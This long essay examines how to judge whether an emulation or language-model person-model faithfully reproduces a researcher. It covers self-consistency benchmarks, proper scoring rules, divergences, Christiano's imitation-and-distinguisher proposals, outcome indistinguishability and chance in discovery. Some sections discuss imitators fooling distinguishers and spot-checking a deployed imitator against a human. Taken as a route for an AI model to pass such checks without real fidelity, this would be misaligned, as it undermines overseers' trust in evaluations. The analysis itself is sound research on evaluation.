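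Occasion noise also affects what an emulation learns, because the person wrote every paper and email in the record on some particular occasion. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* examined this problem with much simpler models. Its 33 undergraduates rated how acceptable it would be to build each of 50 hypothetical utility plants, described how they had decided, and did it all again two weeks later. Average reliability was significantly above zero for the ratings, for predictions from a statistical model of each student, and for predictions from the strategy each student described. The experimenters reasoned that a model can't stand in for someone's judgment if data collected two weeks later would have produced a quite different model. A person-model of Ruth has to meet the same requirement, though nobody can test it by asking her to write her papers again.

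### Would a colleague pass the same test?

An emulation might stay inside Ruth's band without capturing anything specific to her. To tell whether it captures her, we need to know how often other people would also stay inside her band.

For the software estimates, we can compare the first estimates of each pair of consultants on each of the six repeated tasks. In 99 of these 126 comparisons, or 79%, the two estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of each other. So on a single task, a randomly chosen colleague would pass as an emulation of the consultant about four times in five.

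Testing on more tasks makes it much easier to tell a consultant from a colleague, whose estimates may be close enough on any one task but are less likely to be close enough on all of them. Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven consultants, only 6 had first estimates that stayed within the band of each other on all six tasks. Each consultant stayed within the band of their own earlier estimates on all six.

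The fingerprint examiners choose between categories, so we can't calculate an *s* from their results, but we can compare rates of agreement. For difficult identifications, an examiner agrees with their own earlier decision 69% of the time, and a colleague agrees with it 55% of the time. An emulation of the examiner would have to agree with the examiner more than 55% of the time before we could say it had captured anything personal. That leaves a range of 14 percentage points, and distinguishing 60% from 55% takes a lot of cases.

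Differences between people are likely to be larger when a problem is vague. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite an earlier study in which 14 project leaders estimated the effort for one whole software project. The average estimate was 28 months of work, with a standard deviation of 18. They don't count this spread as inconsistency, because the specification was probably incomplete and the project leaders may have had different software in mind. A research problem usually comes with an even looser specification, and how a researcher interprets it is a large part of what we would want an emulation to copy. If researchers differ from one another on open problems much more than each differs from herself, the band could identify a person quite well. But a vague problem also leaves more room for the same researcher to understand it differently on another day, so we can't assume that the differences between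 researchers are much larger.

### How person-models compare with people's own consistency

Experimenters who build person-models often use people's own consistency as a benchmark. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) built models of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the questions again. Each model's prompt included some of this material, but not the questions used for scoring. The model then had to match the person's answers to the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics such as politics, religion and family.

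| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

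These figures are for Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) quotes 86% for the combined model from the project's earlier results, so there has been some progress.

The 92% should be read against a baseline of 75%, which someone who knew nothing about any individual would reach by always giving the most common answer. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above that baseline. The combined model covers 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds, which is still substantial. The interview alone covers half, and demographics cover about a twentieth. Park and colleagues also compared the models with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic model agreed with the generic model more often than with the person (75% against 61%). The combined model agreed more often with the person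 (73% against 64%), so it had learned something specific to the individual.

Part of this success came from finding answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A researcher's papers may contain similar clues about problems close to those she worked on, but probably fewer about a problem she avoided.

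The models did much worse on the economic games, in which people divided money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the combined model had an error of 0.29. So even with two hours of interview and a long survey, the model predicted what people would do with real money no better than the average choice did. That matters for research, where we want to know what someone would do with a problem as well as what she thinks of it.

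A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. Suppose someone gives answer A four times out of five and answer B otherwise. If she is asked twice, she gives the same answer 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. This is the same effect as with Ruth's typical score. A model could therefore reach 100% of someone's self-consistency and still have room to predict her better.

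### Most of what the models miss is not noise

Ahn and colleagues calculated a test-retest ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how consistently people answer the same questions twice. They used Twin-2K-500, a public data set in which 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. The last round repeated 88 earlier questions, with a median gap of about four weeks between the two answers. For 49 questions with a numerical scale, they took each person's departures from the average answer and calculated how much of the variance in those departures persisted the second time.

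The stable part was 61.2%, which is the most any model could explain, because the remaining 38.8% was noise. The data set creators' model explained 5.28%, or about 9% of that maximum. Most of what the model missed was stable, so people's inconsistency doesn't excuse its poor performance.

The same model scores well on the usual measure of accuracy, but predicting the average answer for everyone scores better. Ahn and colleagues found that the model reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, while the average reached 92.6%. The average beat the model in all four data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In behavioural experiments that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from Twin-2K-500, the models likewise reproduced average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

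Of the 61.2 percentage points, only 6.4 came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 54.8 came from people's reactions to individual questions, and the model recovered about a tenth of these. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, but there is no earlier answer for a problem the person never faced.

We can also use these figures to estimate how often a stranger would pass the tolerance-band test. If 38.8% of the variance is noise and the answers follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people's answers to a single question will be within the band of each other about 78% of the time, almost the same as the 79% for the software consultants. Even if noise made up only a tenth of the variance, the figure would be about 46%. So one answer inside the band is very weak evidence of whose answer it is. Fifty questions would distinguish the person from a stranger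 much more reliably, because she should be inside the band on about 47 of them and a stranger on about 39.

Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging than these, for several possible reasons. They gave their models long interviews and used a much stronger language model than GPT-4.1-mini, which produced the 5.28% result. The questions also differed. Ahn and colleagues' model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the question-specific variance on ten questions about government policy, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions, although people's reactions were about equally stable on both. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes, so its questions are probably more like the policy questions. In both studies, the models seem to do best when the records are closely related to the question.

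The models may also fail to use what the records contain. Ahn and colleagues fitted a fairly simple statistical model to the same records and let it learn from other people's answers to each question. It explained 15.35% of the variance, nearly three times as much as the language model. Something similar might work for a researcher if her colleagues tried the new problem, since their answers could show which features of a person's past work go with which approach. But many colleagues would have to spend time on the problem.

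### Random error and a constant lean

A person's occasion noise goes in both directions. Ruth scores a plan too high by her own standards on one day and too low on another. An emulation that scored every plan 5 points too high would make a different kind of error, which the band is poor at detecting.

Suppose again that *s* is 5 points, and that the emulation varies as much as Ruth does but also leans 5 points in favour of every plan. On any one plan, it will be within 13.9 points of Ruth's score about 89% of the time, compared with 95% for an emulation that doesn't lean. Someone who checked a handful of plans would not notice the lean. But over 50 plans, random errors mostly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the average difference between Ruth and an emulation that doesn't lean would be less than 2 points 95% of the time, so a 5-point lean would be obvious.

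People have generous and severe days too, but such shifts probably wouldn't make Ruth lean 5 points from one session to the next. In Ahn and colleagues' figures, only 1.3 of the 38.8 percentage points of noise came from a shift in a person's answers as a whole between the two occasions. If Ruth is like those people, allowing for this shift widens the limit on the average difference from 2 points to about 3, so a lean of 5 is still too large.

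A single measure of error can hide whether an emulation is biased. Kahneman gives the formula that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error. An emulation with no bias and 5 points of noise around Ruth's typical scores has a mean squared error of 25, and so does one with 5 points of bias and no noise. The first makes the sort of errors Ruth makes, while the second repeats an error she doesn't make every time it gives a score. The second is worse if many copies are going to choose between research plans on her behalf.

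It therefore makes sense to use two limits. An emulation's individual answers may differ from the person's by as much as her own answers vary, but its average over many answers should hardly differ from hers. If the emulation scores theoretical plans 5 points too high and experiments 5 points too low, these errors can cancel out over a mixed set, so we would have to average each kind of plan separately.

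### Problems that nobody can meet twice

All of these measurements depend on people answering the same question again as if for the first time. Grimstad and Jørgensen point out that this requires them to have forgotten their earlier answer and learned nothing significant since. This works for one small estimate in a list of 60, but not for a problem Ruth spent six months on, because she would remember what she tried and how it turned out. So we can never observe how much her first approach to such a problem would have varied, even for the problems she did face.

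The best available substitute is to retest her on small judgments that are part of research. She could rank ten proposals, guess which of several experiments will succeed, or pick the weakest step in an argument, then do it again some months later with the same items mixed in among new ones. This would give a band for those judgments, which would be more relevant than a band from survey questions, which people answer in seconds without having to work anything out.

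Knowing how consistent a person is on small judgments would still not tell us how consistent they are over a whole project. In some kinds of work the errors partly cancel out. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each consultant's six estimates, the inconsistency of the total was 36%, compared with a median of 50% for single tasks. But research decisions often depend on one another. If Ruth decides to look for a proof, she next has to choose a theorem to aim for, but if she decides to run an experiment, she has to choose which data to collect. If a project involves ten such decisions in a row and she would repeat each one 90% of the time, the chance that she would repeat all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A person who is quite consistent at every step could therefore produce a different project more often than not, and an emulation that did the same would not be unfaithful for that reason alone.

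We could give a brain emulation the same problem repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts, by restoring its saved state each time. This would directly measure the variation in the copy's work. We could infer the variation in Ruth's work from it only if the copy were already faithful to her in this respect, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Language models can also answer the same question repeatedly, but the variation in their answers may have nothing to do with the variation in hers.

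It is also unclear whether an emulation should try to remove occasion noise. Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, and told Nesterak that in creative work you don't want everyone to be identical. Suppose Ruth would take her usual approach to a problem four days out of five, and on the fifth would try something odd that occasionally works. An emulation that always took the usual approach would match her more often than she matches herself, but it would never try the odd one.

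## Should the target be one answer or a distribution?

Suppose that under stated conditions, Ruth would take approach A to a problem with a probability of 60%, approach B with 30% and approach C with 10%. An emulation that always takes A would match her 60% of the time. One that picks at random with the same probabilities as hers would match her only 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1), even though it reproduces her distribution exactly. A team that selects emulations by how often they match people's answers will therefore tend to choose ones that never try B or C.

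### Scoring a distribution

Meteorologists had a similar problem, because a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 60% shouldn't be able to score better by saying 100%. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in 1950. Let *p* stand for Ruth's probabilities, *q* for the emulation's, and S(*q*, *p*) for the average penalty that *q* receives when the answers really follow *p*. The penalty is a proper scoring rule if

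S(*p*, *p*) ≤ S(*q*, *p*) for every *q*

and it is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *q* = *p*. Under such a rule, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) puts it, "honesty is the best policy". The match rate fails this test, since an emulation gains 14 percentage points by treating A as certain.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the emulation gave to Ruth's actual answer. An emulation that gives her true probabilities has an average penalty of 0.90. One that gives 90%, 5% and 5% averages 1.26, which is worse than the 1.10 it would get from equal probabilities, which require no information about her. An emulation that gives A a probability of 100% has an infinite average penalty, because 40% of the time Ruth chooses an answer to which it gave zero probability.

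The Brier score is also strictly proper. For each approach, we take the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if she takes the approach, 0 if she doesn't), square it, and add up the squares. Stating the true probabilities gives the best average score, 0.54, compared with 0.67 for an even split and 0.80 for certainty about A.

Strictly proper rules all rank the same distribution best, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank two wrong distributions differently. Suppose an emulation gives 60% to A, 40% to B and nothing to C. Its Brier score of 0.56 is much better than that of an even split across all three, but its logarithmic score is infinitely worse. The logarithmic score makes sense if ruling out something Ruth might do would be a serious error, while the Brier score is more reasonable if a rare approach hardly matters.

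All of this requires probabilities from the emulation, and one way to get them is to ask for them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographics and political views of General Social Survey respondents, then asked for either the person's answer or a probability for each possible answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking the most probable answer instead of the stated one raised accuracy only from 56% to 59%. But asking for probabilities reduced the mismatch between the model's and people's overall distributions of answers from 0.082 to 0.017, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum mismatch).

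The probabilities predicted individuals less well. Sonnet's average logarithmic score was 0.84, while a simple table of how people with similar demographics answer scored 0.81. The model had described a group fairly well, but if 60% of people like Ruth always choose A, that doesn't mean Ruth chooses A 60% of the time.

The other way is to run the emulation repeatedly and count its answers, but the spread of those answers is often wrong. Ahn and colleagues found that for some outcomes, their language model predicted the same response for everyone. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated individuals cluster on the model's most likely answer, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that the wrong amount of spread was the main source of error in most experimental conditions. These studies examined variation among people, so they are only indirect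 evidence about variation within one person. Still, they give little reason to assume that a model's random variation resembles Ruth's.

### Covering every option or keeping to one

No real emulation will reproduce Ruth's probabilities exactly, so it matters which errors our measure tolerates. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

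forward divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

reverse divergence = sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*)

The sums run over all possible answers and are measured in nats. The forward divergence is how much an emulation's average logarithmic score exceeds the best possible average. For the emulation that stated 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 1.26 − 0.90, or 0.36 nats. It also measures how quickly Ruth's answers would expose the error. After eight independent problems with these same probabilities, the evidence would typically favour her true probabilities over the emulation's by about 18 to 1.

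To see what each direction penalizes, we can add an approach D that Ruth would never take:

| Emulation | A | B | C | D | Match rate | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | infinite | 0.51 |
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Sometimes D | 55% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 41.5% | 0.11 | infinite |

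The forward divergence is infinite if the emulation leaves out anything Ruth might do, but it rises only slightly if the emulation takes D one time in ten. An imitator trained to reduce it will therefore tend to cover every option, even if that means including some bad ones. The reverse divergence is infinite if the emulation does anything Ruth would never do, but it stays fairly low if the emulation always chooses A. Language models are ordinarily trained to predict text, which minimizes the forward divergence, so a person-model fine-tuned on Ruth's papers mainly learns to include everything she might do.

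Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show how trying to cover every option can fail. In their example, a racing driver sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right, but the imitator can only choose steering angles from a bell curve of fixed width. To cover both left and right, it has to centre the curve between them, so it drives into the obstacle. If it minimizes the reverse divergence instead, it settles on one side and gets past. Ke and colleagues argue that imitating one of the expert's habits is often enough, particularly if the expert has no clear preference.

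The same thing can happen with research plans. Suppose Ruth would either reduce a problem to a system of three variables and prove a theorem about it, or take a large AI system and measure what it does. A compromise might use a system with a few thousand variables, which she would never propose because it would be too big for her proof and too small for the measurements to reveal much about large systems. Or suppose the theorem would take her 2 weeks and the measurements 26, and she is equally likely to choose either. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is 14 weeks, which is wrong whichever she chooses. Averaging worked for Ruth's scores in the earlier examples because they clustered around one value, but it fails when her answers form separate clusters.

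A language model isn't restricted to a bell curve, and can give high probability to both plans and almost none to the compromise. But it can still mix the plans if it treats connected decisions as separate. Suppose Ruth pairs a proof with a small system half the time, and measurements with a large system the other half. An emulation that picks each option half the time, but makes the two choices independently, will pair a proof with a large system or measurements with a small one in half of its plans. Checking each decision separately wouldn't reveal the error. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between whole sequences of actions is at least as large as the divergence between average single steps, and it can be much larger. The target should therefore be a distribution over whole pieces of work.

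### A distinguisher of equal ability

We often can't list the possible answers and assign each a probability, especially if an answer is four pages long. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asked which differences from the original are acceptable in a brain emulation. He worried about consistent errors in one direction. For example, if every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, the copy could become a psychopath.

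In a comment below Yudkowsky's text, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that it should be hard to tell the copy from the original by their inputs and outputs. He wanted a modeler and a distinguisher of equal competence, with the modeler trying to fool the distinguisher. A much weaker distinguisher might miss important differences, while a much stronger one could presumably identify any copy by something as trivial as a punctuation habit.

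This standard favours a distribution. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a distinguisher sees Ruth's choice of approach or the emulation's. If the emulation chooses in the same proportions as Ruth, the distinguisher can't do better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. If the emulation always takes A, which gives it the highest match rate, the distinguisher can answer "emulation" whenever it sees A and "Ruth" otherwise, and will be right 70% of the time. With five independent problems of this kind, it would be right 96% of the time.

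Christiano called his standard a starting point with many subtleties. It depends on the distinguisher learning to notice the differences that matter. He thought this was probably easy if the distinguisher was powerful and the difference was really important, but expected Yudkowsky to think it far too hard to count on. The distinguisher also needs to learn from real work by the person being emulated, who has produced none on a problem they never faced.

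### The robot that mimics best by failing

Christiano had also objected to imitation as a goal. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog, grants that a perfect imitator would be about as safe as its user. But machines and people have different abilities, so a realistic imitator won't be perfect, and the best imperfect imitation may be useless.

In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. A robot can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or knock the pile over just as the person does. Because the person never takes 10 seconds, only the collapse matches something the person does.

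| Robot | Matches the person | Reverse divergence | Best distinguisher is right, on one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats | 97.5% |
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise succeeds slowly | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |

By the first two measures, the robot that always fails is the best imitator. On the third, it ties with a robot that fails as often as the person does. The forward divergence can't be used to rank the three robots, because it is infinite for any robot that never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, and none of them ever does. Even if the person took 10 seconds in one trial out of a thousand, the robot that always succeeds slowly would have a reverse divergence of 6.9 nats, more than twice that of the robot that always fails.

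Something similar could happen with Ruth, who would decline the problem in the earlier table 10% of the time. Suppose an emulation can't reproduce her proofs but can write either a convincing refusal or sound proposals in a clumsier style that she would never use. If it always refuses, its reverse divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Writing the clumsy proposals would make the divergence infinite, even though the team would probably prefer them.

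Christiano's most obvious remedy was to stop requiring a match and have the system maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He considered this sensible, but also looked for a way to repair imitation to avoid some of the problems with maximization.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the repair as a game between a person called Hugh and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur each attempt a task, and Eva tries to tell their attempts apart. Arthur tries to look like Hugh. Hugh always completes the task, but in the way that makes him look most like Arthur. In the block-stacking example, Hugh can slow down and take 10 seconds. Arthur can then match him by stacking slowly, but can no longer pass as Hugh by failing, because Hugh never fails.

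This works only if there is a way of doing the task that Hugh and Arthur can both manage. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common. Hugh also has to understand what lets Eva tell him apart from Arthur. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star that the AI system can't learn to collect. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI system then wastes its effort trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could otherwise score as well as the human. The human can fix this by ignoring the stars, but in harder cases the difference may be difficult to find or avoid.

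The repair has a drawback for someone who wants an emulation of Ruth, because it changes the target from how she would normally work to how she works when she is trying to be easy to imitate. It also needs her cooperation, so it can't help with someone who has died. And the game assumes that Hugh always completes the task, which nobody can promise for an unsolved research problem. Christiano suggested a way to keep checking Arthur once he is in use. Most of Arthur's actions go ahead, but now and then the system pauses and Hugh works on the same case without seeing what Arthur did. Eva then tries to tell their answers apart, so a few never-faced problems become held-out questions.

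### A probability for something that happens at most once

We can't work out Ruth's chances on a problem she never faced by counting. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor may say that a patient has a 60% chance of surviving five years, but those five years happen only once. If the doctor knows only the patient's age and the shape of a tumour, 60% can mean that 60% of patients with the same age and tumour shape survive. But once the doctor also has the patient's whole genome, no other patient matches, so there is no group to count.

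One response is to test the probabilities across many cases. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. We could check this on Ruth's held-out work. Suppose she tried to prove something on 70 of 100 problems. An emulation that gives a 70% chance of her trying a proof on every problem is perfectly calibrated, although it can't tell the problems apart. An emulation that correctly predicts her choice every time, with certainty, is also perfectly calibrated. The logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 0.61 for the first and 0 for the second.

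We can also ask for calibration within groups of problems. Suppose data were easy to get for 50 of the 100 problems, and Ruth tried a proof on 20 of those and on all of the other 50. The emulation that always predicts 70% is then miscalibrated in both groups. Dwork and colleagues call a predictor multi-calibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. This test finds only errors that show up in the chosen groups.

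Outcome indistinguishability turns calibration into a test with a distinguisher. For each problem, we simulate an answer by tossing a coin weighted by the emulation's stated probability. We then give the distinguisher either the problem with Ruth's real answer or the problem with the simulated answer. The emulation passes if, for every distinguisher in a chosen class,

|Pr(accepts a real answer) − Pr(accepts a simulated answer)| ≤ ε

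where ε is a small tolerance. Dwork and colleagues describe four versions, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of survival. The board may see only patients and outcomes, or it may also see the predicted probabilities. In the stricter versions, it may ask for predictions about patients of its own choosing, or read the program's code. When the board sees only the predictions for the sampled patients, the test is essentially equivalent to multi-calibration. If it can query the program, it can catch more, and Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should have at least this much access. A team auditing an emulation of Ruth could similarly vary the problem's wording or the available data and see whether the probabilities change sensibly.

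An emulation can pass this test and still give the wrong probability for every problem. Suppose Ruth would certainly try a proof on half of a set of problems and certainly not on the other half, but no distinguisher with realistic computing power can tell which half a problem belongs to. An emulation that gives a 50% chance of her trying a proof on each problem will pass, and nobody could detect the error from the record, even though Ruth was never uncertain about what to do.

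Making the distinguisher more powerful than the emulation doesn't necessarily help. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that every yes-or-no function has a simulator that fools distinguishers far larger than itself, even if the function is too complex for a program of the simulator's size to approximate. The result is theoretical, since the guaranteed bound on the simulator's size is astronomically large. But it means that fooling a distinguisher of equal or greater ability doesn't prove that the simulator gets individual answers right.

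Calibration and outcome indistinguishability, like other tests on held-out questions, guarantee nothing about the kinds of problem Ruth avoided. Even on problems like those in the test, their guarantees hold only on average. Someone also has to decide what counts as an answer. "She tried a proof" is easy to record, but two proofs can differ so much that treating them as the same answer misses what the team wanted to know.

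### What to give the reader

One good reason to want a single answer anyway is accountability. If Ruth signs a proposal, her critics know what to attack, and she has to defend it or withdraw it. No single thing she does can refute an emulation that gives 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. If the emulation produces many proposals and someone picks one, that person becomes partly responsible for the result.

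Another reason is the time it takes to read many samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing approach C at least once, a team would need 29 independent samples. At four pages each, that makes 116 pages, most of them variations on A. A busy team might reasonably prefer the four pages that Ruth would most likely have written.

But "most likely" is misleading for long texts. There are countless ways to write a four-page proposal that takes approach A, so the 60% is spread thinly among them, while a refusal may take only one sentence. Even if Ruth would refuse just 10% of the time, the single most likely text could be "Sorry, this isn't my area." The team therefore has to group texts by approach, find the most likely group, and take a complete piece of work from it.

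The distribution also contains more information than the top answer alone. The team can use it to find her most likely approach, and if A fails, they can see that B was her next choice.

It therefore seems best to judge fidelity by the distribution but still give the reader one worked-out answer. The team could read four pages on approach A, with a note that Ruth had a 60% chance of taking it and a line or two about B and C. The effort put into C should not depend only on its 10% probability, because C may be the one that would have solved the problem.

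## How much of a scientist's discovery is chance?

Suppose Ruth solves a hard problem. If we could send her back to the beginning, she might choose another approach, or choose the same one and get stuck. Nobody can do this with a person, so the evidence about how she would do is indirect.

### Which paper turns out to matter

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that scientists mostly produced their great works in the periods when they produced the most work overall. According to Sarnecka Lab (2017), the models that fitted his data best gave every piece of work the same chance of success, regardless of when in a career it came. Simonton called this the equal-odds rule. In *Scientific Creativity as Constrained Stochastic Behavior* (2003), he argued that scientific creativity can be modelled as a partly random process of combining ideas. Roughly, a scientist's training limits the ideas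 she can combine, but luck plays a large part in which combination she finds.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they called the random-impact rule. Most physicists published their most-cited paper within their first 20 years. This pattern reflects only when physicists write most of their papers, because it also appeared when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers.

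Some physicists still had much more success than others who wrote as many papers. To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model:

citations = *Q* × *p*

*Q* is a fixed number for each scientist. The luck term *p* is the potential of a particular project, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution. *Q* seems fairly stable. The researchers estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, and for 95% of them the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

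Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of the two parts add. They are 0.21 for *Q* and 0.93 for *p*, so the luck term accounts for about 82% of the variance between papers. These figures imply that if we pick two papers by the same physicist, half the time one will have at least 2.5 times as many citations as the other. For two papers by different physicists, that ratio rises only to about 2.8.

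*p* covers everything that differs between one person's papers, including good judgment about a particular project, so it doesn't follow that discovery is four-fifths luck. Each career in the data also happened only once. The most-cited paper of Kenneth Wilson, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, was the 17th of his 48. Its place in the sequence was unpredictable under the random-impact rule, but that doesn't mean Wilson would have written a different paper if he had started again. A scientist who would produce the same papers every time could still fit the model.

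Citations also depend on how other people receive the work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that when teams of structural biologists raced to publish the same discovery, the losing teams received 21% fewer citations. *Q* may partly measure reception too. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) claims that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, and that an extended model of this copying could also explain the physicists' results. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that *Q* might reflect a scientist's education or institution, and that their equations would be the same if it did. An emulation of Ruth would not reproduce any part of her *Q* that came from her employer's reputation.

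Later studies mostly support the random-impact rule. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in film, music and books. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the rule failed in a sample of academics whose careers were lined up by the year they got tenure, although it held in every comparison sample. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to come close together, though the streak can start at any point in a career.

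A streak might mean that one success helps to cause the next. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate this kind of momentum from a lasting personal factor. They studied programmers who publish packages of code for others to build on, and measured a work's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They then compared works that were *k* places apart in the same person's career:

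correlation(*k*) = *A* + *B* × *ρ*^*k*

A lasting factor makes even distant works similar in impact, so it appears in the constant *A*. Momentum fades as works get further apart, so it appears in the second term, where *ρ* is less than 1. In the main analysis, the lasting factor explained only about a fifth of the persistence in people's success, and the rest behaved like momentum. If research works the same way, one lucky early paper could have affected Ruth's career for years. But the fading could have other causes, such as a programmer staying with one popular kind of software for a while.

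### When several people find the same thing

Some discoveries seem too inevitable for luck to matter. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 that two or more people had made independently. Their examples, quoted in Kelly (2010), include five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 such "multiples", and Simonton collected 1,434. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's conclusion that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". It also mentions that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and that other scientists made them again.

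However, a field can be almost certain to make a discovery that each person in it is very unlikely to make. Suppose 100 researchers work separately on a problem, and each has a 3% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The chance that at least two succeed is about 80%, so the discovery would probably end up on a list like Merton's.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. This fits the example, where a researcher with a 20% chance of success would fail four times out of five. She is still worth about seven ordinary colleagues, because seven people with a 3% chance each have a 19% chance between them.

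Merton also pointed out that lists of multiples include the people who succeeded but leave out those who tried and failed, so we can't use the lists to work out any one person's chance of making a discovery. The same list could result from 20 researchers who each had a good chance or from 2,000 who each had a tiny one.

The real pattern also differs from the example. If everyone worked independently and had the same small chance of making a given discovery, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups of co-discoverers are rare. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked at four data sets, including Merton's and Simonton's, and found more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. Perhaps some problems attract far more people than others, or researchers pick up hints from one another.

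Two people credited with the same discovery may produce quite different work. Li and colleagues count Alonzo Church and Alan Turing as co-discoverers because both reworked Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof within about a year of each other. Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus, while Turing imagined a simple machine. Li and colleagues argue that science would have advanced even if Church's framework had become dominant. But an emulation of Turing that produced the lambda calculus would have solved the problem in Church's way rather than Turing's.

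### A market that ran eight times

According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, convincing proof that something was inevitable would require running history more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, usually called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of visitors.

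The worlds produced different hits. The experimenters measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among visitors who chose independently. In a second experiment, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs ranked by downloads, which made success more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the study with 2,930 people from a rather different population and got similar results.

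The visitors and songs were alike in every world, so the experimenters could not have predicted which songs would win, however much they knew about either. Small early differences grew because later visitors copied earlier ones. Scientists also see what their colleagues read and cite, so a paper's fame plausibly depends partly on the same process. The experimenters thought social influence was much stronger in real cultural markets than on their website.

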